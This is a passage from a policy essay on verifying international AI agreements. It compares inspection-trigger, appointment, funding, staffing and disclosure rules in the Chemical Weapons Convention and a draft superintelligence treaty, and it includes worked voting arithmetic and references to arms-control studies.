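4. It then runs tests on the data and releases only the results, such as whether the work broke an agreed rule.

Neither country would see the other's secrets. Some advanced chips already have features that could produce the commitments, or countries could add equipment to the networks that connect the chips. Developing that equipment might take only months of concentrated effort, although Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of adding it on a large scale are still unclear. They judge that governments could not verify rules on computation in data centres today but probably could after five years of serious work. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons. They stress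 that every method has weaknesses and recommend combining several.

The conclusions depend on two large assumptions. The first is political will, without which Harack and colleagues say AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. The second is the neutral data centre. "Neutral" here means that each side watches the other, so the centre does not need staff without loyalties. This makes it more plausible than a proposal that relies on an impartial director. But the building has to be in some country, and a government that left the agreement might seize whatever was on its territory.

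Verification equipment would reduce the need to delegate to people, who may be influenced by their careers or governments. People would still have to design it, maintain it and interpret unclear results. If it made a million checks a day and one in 100,000 gave an ambiguous answer, they would have ten cases a day to investigate. The two countries could leave these to a joint team of their own officials, who would be ordinary agents of their governments and might deadlock. Or they could ask outside experts to decide, which would raise the same questions about access and pressure on a smaller scale.

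This approach also suits the two leading powers, the United States and China, better than it suits other countries. A government with few chips and no specialists could not take part in the checks and would have to believe what the two powers announced. They might agree to ignore each other's breaches, and no third country would find out even if the equipment worked perfectly. Other governments would need a representative with access to the results, so they would have to delegate even if the United States and China did not.

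## Which rules would make an AI verification body more or less independent?

If governments delegated checks on AI to an international body, five choices about its rules would most affect its independence: who can start an inspection, who appoints and removes its head, who funds it, who employs the inspectors and who may publish the findings.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW has applied since 1997, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* show how widely such rules can differ. The latter is a draft treaty against superintelligence, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The draft takes its council's procedures from the IAEA and is offered as an illustration.

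### Who can start an inspection?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, and three-quarters of all its members must vote to stop the inspection. That takes 31 of the 41 members, so any 11 can prevent it, even if they only abstain or stay away.

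The requesting and inspected countries may not take part in the vote. If both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, but stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes, so nine members are enough to prevent that.

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It puts the burden on supporters of an inspection instead, because *Article X* requires a majority of the council to approve one. *Article III* gives the council 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, so approval would take eight votes, compared with 21 on a council of 41. Neither article stops the suspected country from voting. The number needed could be even lower, because Article III specifies only "a majority" and lets the council meet with ten members present. If a majority of those present were enough, six votes could approve an inspection.

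If 15 members of a 41-seat council always opposed inspections, they would hold roughly the same share of seats as a bloc of five on a 15-seat council.

| Rule | Members needed for the inspection to go ahead | With the bloc opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, 41 seats | 11 who do not vote to stop it | 11 of the other 26 |
| Draft treaty's rule, 41 seats | 21 who vote for it | 21 of the other 26 |
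| Draft treaty's rule, 15 seats | 8 who vote for it | 8 of the other 10 |

If the bloc opposes an inspection, the convention's rule lets it proceed as long as 42 per cent of the remaining members don't vote against it, while the draft treaty's rule requires about 80 per cent of them to vote in favour. Abstentions widen the difference. If the other 26 members split into 8 in favour, 6 against and 12 abstaining, opponents have 21 votes, which is ten too few to stop the inspection under the convention. Under the draft treaty, the inspection would fail because it would be 13 votes short.

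Governments often abstain at the OPCW. FDD (2021), an American think tank that wanted Washington to win more votes there, counted 27 members that usually sided with Russia and 38 that often abstained. In 2020 the council adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Even that majority would be two votes short of the number needed to stop an inspection.

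Governments have a good reason to want more control, because a rival could request inspections to look at legitimate secrets. The convention lets an inspected country protect sensitive installations that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and the council can consider making a member that abuses the right to request inspections pay for the inspection. The draft treaty limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, unless a majority of the council changes the number. The United States and China would have the most to lose from the convention's rule, since they have most of the large data centres. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it was concerned about protecting proprietary information.

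Rules that make inspections easy to start achieve little if no government requests one. In the convention's first decade, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request a challenge inspection. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue that governments do not make such requests when a great power protects the suspected country. They would let unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The draft treaty partly removes the need for a government to act first, because its council can also take up a case that the agency's own analysts have found.

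Automatic triggers would produce false alarms. Suppose equipment checks 5,000 sites in one country every month and wrongly flags one check in a thousand. Inspectors would make 60 unnecessary visits a year, three times the draft treaty's limit. Governments would fight over how sensitive the equipment should be, and the country with the most sites would want it less sensitive. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which would at least settle the argument before anyone knew which country it would hurt.

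Inspectors inside a building still need permission to see particular records. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for settling disputes over access, designed for private bodies that would test companies' AI systems under national law. Before testing begins, the evaluators would record what they need and why, and a separate oversight body would check that the request is proportionate. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

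Governments could write the same steps into a treaty. But while a national court can punish a company that ignores the arbitrator, an international body would have to report a defiant government to other governments.

### Who appoints and removes the head?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, the Conference of all members appoints the Director-General on the council's recommendation, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The nuclear test-ban treaty has the same rule, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce it. At the IAEA, according to Wasil and colleagues, a candidate for Director General needs the support of two-thirds of the Board and then the approval of the General Conference.

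Article VIII contains no rule on dismissal, but the Conference still removed José Bustani, in a vote in which abstentions did not count. The draft treaty does have a rule, under which its council appoints and recalls the director by a two-thirds majority. That is ten votes if all 15 members count. Any six members could then block a recall, so the five permanent members of the Security Council would need one more vote to do so. But the draft does not specify whether the majority is two-thirds of all members or only of those voting. If abstentions did not count, six governments could recall a director over the opposition of two while the other seven abstained.

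A director would be safer if dismissal required two-thirds of all members, a stated ground such as serious misconduct, and a hearing before people the council had not chosen. The argument for looser rules is that directors can be incompetent without committing misconduct. A country that benefits from a lenient director could also easily gather six votes to protect the director.

Reappointment gives governments a less visible form of control. A director in the third year of a four-year term knows which members will vote on reappointment, and may delay an awkward finding until after the vote. A single term of six or seven years would remove that temptation, although the director might still hope for another international post.

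Large contributors would probably resist a head whom they could neither reward nor easily dismiss. Small states would object that, under the draft treaty, the assembly in which each of them has a vote plays no part in choosing the director. All countries would have to accept the risk of deadlock, since any six members of the 15-seat council could leave the post empty. Letting the outgoing director stay until members agree on a successor would keep the inspectors at work, but it would also give that director's supporters a reason to block every candidate.

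### Who pays?

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties divide their costs among members using the UN's scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. A member loses its vote once it owes two full years of contributions. This penalty is mild, because a government whose share is a fifth of the budget can withhold almost 40 per cent of a year's spending before it loses its one vote out of 193 in the OPCW's Conference.

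The draft treaty also relies on assessed contributions, with a floor and a ceiling set by its council. A low ceiling would make the agency less dependent on its richest members, but everyone else would have to pay more, and middle-income countries would probably object. Members could also contribute voluntarily to safety research and to helping countries build expertise. The draft does not include inspections among the uses for voluntary money, which is sensible given Graham's argument that earmarked money replaces joint control with separate deals.

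Earmarking would give a government less to lose by carrying out a threat to withhold money from an inspectorate. Suppose one government provides $20 million of the inspectorate's $100 million budget. If the money is part of its ordinary dues and it stops paying, all inspections shrink by about a fifth, including inspections of its rivals. If it has earmarked the money for inspections in its own region, it can end those inspections and leave the rest untouched.

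Governments like earmarking their contributions because they can show their parliaments what the money bought. Members that refuse to raise a new inspectorate's common budget might also pay for equipment they care about. The rules could let donors choose the type of equipment but not the countries where inspectors use it.

AI companies now choose and pay their own private evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues want to end this. They compare the present market to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. In their scheme, companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The conflict of interest that Kalkar and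 colleagues describe is real, although some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and so have a stake in a well-funded market.

An international inspectorate could adopt a reserve more easily than a compulsory fee. In the United States, a company that refuses to pay a similar fee, which funds the oversight of auditors, faces legal action, but nobody can take such action against a government. Members could pay a year's inspection costs into a reserve when they join, so that inspections would not suffer until a year after a large contributor stopped paying.

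### Who employs the inspectors?

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side trusted the results because its own people had collected them, and nobody expected the inspectors to be neutral.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification provisions in a database of arms-control agreements at Uppsala University. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 provisions. In larger agreements they do so under 53 per cent of provisions, and international bodies do the rest. Of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections, 9 assign them to international bodies. These figures describe what governments wrote into treaties, so they don't show who inspected more honestly.

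Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari conclude from the same database that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and a government could dismiss a rival's findings as political more easily than an inspectorate's. Countries without AI specialists would probably prefer international staff too.

The draft treaty uses the agency's own officials but requires both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the team. Under the convention, the Director-General designates the team. Requiring both countries' approval could leave very few inspectors. Suppose the agency has 200 inspectors, and one country rejects 120 of them while the other rejects 100. At most 80 would be acceptable to both, and if the countries rejected mostly different people, there might be none. Dual approval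 would do less damage if each country had to approve a list once a year, before it knew which sites the agency would visit, and could reject only a fixed number of inspectors.

Pay would be a problem even if governments did not interfere in hiring. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service. Such a limit stops officials from becoming entrenched, but an AI inspector in their sixth year might well be looking for a job at a company under inspection.

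Governments or companies could lend experts and continue to pay them, which would solve the shortage but divide the experts' loyalties. Higher salaries would be better if members were willing to fund them. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. In an international inspectorate, the more likely conflict is that inspectors hope to work for a company they inspect. Banning them from doing so for a year or two after they leave would address this, but it would make recruitment even harder.

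### Who may publish the findings?

After a challenge inspection, the convention requires the Director-General to send the final report promptly to the two countries involved, the council and every other member. The council reviews the report but has no right to withhold it. Under the draft treaty, inspectors pass only relevant information to the council, and Article X gives other members no right to see it. Disclosure is similarly limited for tests of AI models, where the agency "may provide a summary of the test results" under Article XIII.

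Automatic circulation makes it much harder for one government to have a finding withheld, because the director doesn't decide who receives it. It would help most of the countries that have no testers or intelligence services of their own. The countries with the most advanced AI would object, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly for security. A detailed account of how inspectors got a model to design a weapon could help somebody repeat it, and a description of a data centre could help a spy.

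Publishing different versions for different readers would partly answer this objection. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous results from many evaluations. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. The company could reply to the findings and correct faults, but unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

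Their scheme also makes "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so a company could not avoid a bad report by withholding documents. An inspectorate needs that option at least as much. If it could report only compliance or a breach, its staff would have to guess whenever a country denied them access, and a frightened director would tend to guess in the country's favour.

### What past agreements have granted

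A self-published analysis from 2026 looked at 128 agreements in the Uppsala database to see who gains power from verification. It coded each agreement for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and other duties) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two countries had stronger inspections and heavier duties than those with many members, which offered more consultation. The analysis warns that an AI body could give most countries a seat and a complaints procedure while a few kept the real authority.

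The warning is reasonable, but the numbers support it only weakly. The work came out of a hackathon, and the summary gives the direction of the relationships but not their size. Access and burden may also rise together almost by definition, because one party's right to inspect is another's duty to admit inspectors. The coding records whether a mechanism exists but not whom it affects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild by this method, as noted in the analysis, although it requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections from which the five recognised nuclear powers are exempt.

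*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of parties. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections are automatic. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored 54 to 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Wan and colleagues think the two powers accepted strict checks because each had the same reason and ability to demand them from the other. They chose how to weight the features during a two-day research event. They also used the same database, so their result is only partly independent evidence. Still, it suggests that the United States and China might accept checks from each other that they would refuse from a body with 150 members.

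Strict rules might also put governments off joining. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, tested this on the 128 agreements by looking at countries that signed a treaty but never ratified it. Neither the number of verification mechanisms nor the presence of dispute procedures had a statistically significant relationship with failure to ratify. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a strong inspectorate, but negotiators usually remove the clauses that important countries reject before anyone signs, so the signed treaties cannot show how those countries would have reacted to stricter ones.

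### Which rules are hardest to get round?

Lall found that formal autonomy was a poor guide to actual autonomy, so attention to the wording of rules may seem misplaced. His score did not cover who can start an inspection or who receives the report, and those rules might be a better guide. But there is no evidence that they are, and governments that ignore one kind of rule may ignore another.

Member states' promises not to influence staff are probably the easiest rules to break, because a breach can go unnoticed. OPCW members make such a promise, but an ambassador could still pressure the director in a private telephone call. Funding rules are also easy to break, though other members would notice. Rules that protect the director from dismissal are somewhat stronger, because a government can stop paying on its own but needs allies to dismiss the director.

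The convention's inspection rule would also still work if the council departed from its rules in the most common way, by seeking consensus instead of voting. The OPCW's council may decide by vote but has generally sought consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. If members insisted on consensus to stop an inspection, a single government could keep it going, whereas the same practice in the draft treaty's council would let a single government, possibly the one under suspicion, prevent an inspection.

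Automatic circulation of the report looks like the hardest rule to evade. It needs no vote and no request from a government, every member would notice if a report failed to arrive, and nobody can take a report back once 193 governments have read it. A government that wanted to change the message would have to influence the staff while they were still writing, or rely on them to soften it unprompted. Kalkar and colleagues suggest recording a test plan in advance. If members could see the plan, either would be riskier, because they could ask about any planned test missing from the report.

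A country could still refuse to let the inspectors in. But the convention requires the final report to assess how much access and cooperation they received, so every other member would learn of the obstruction.
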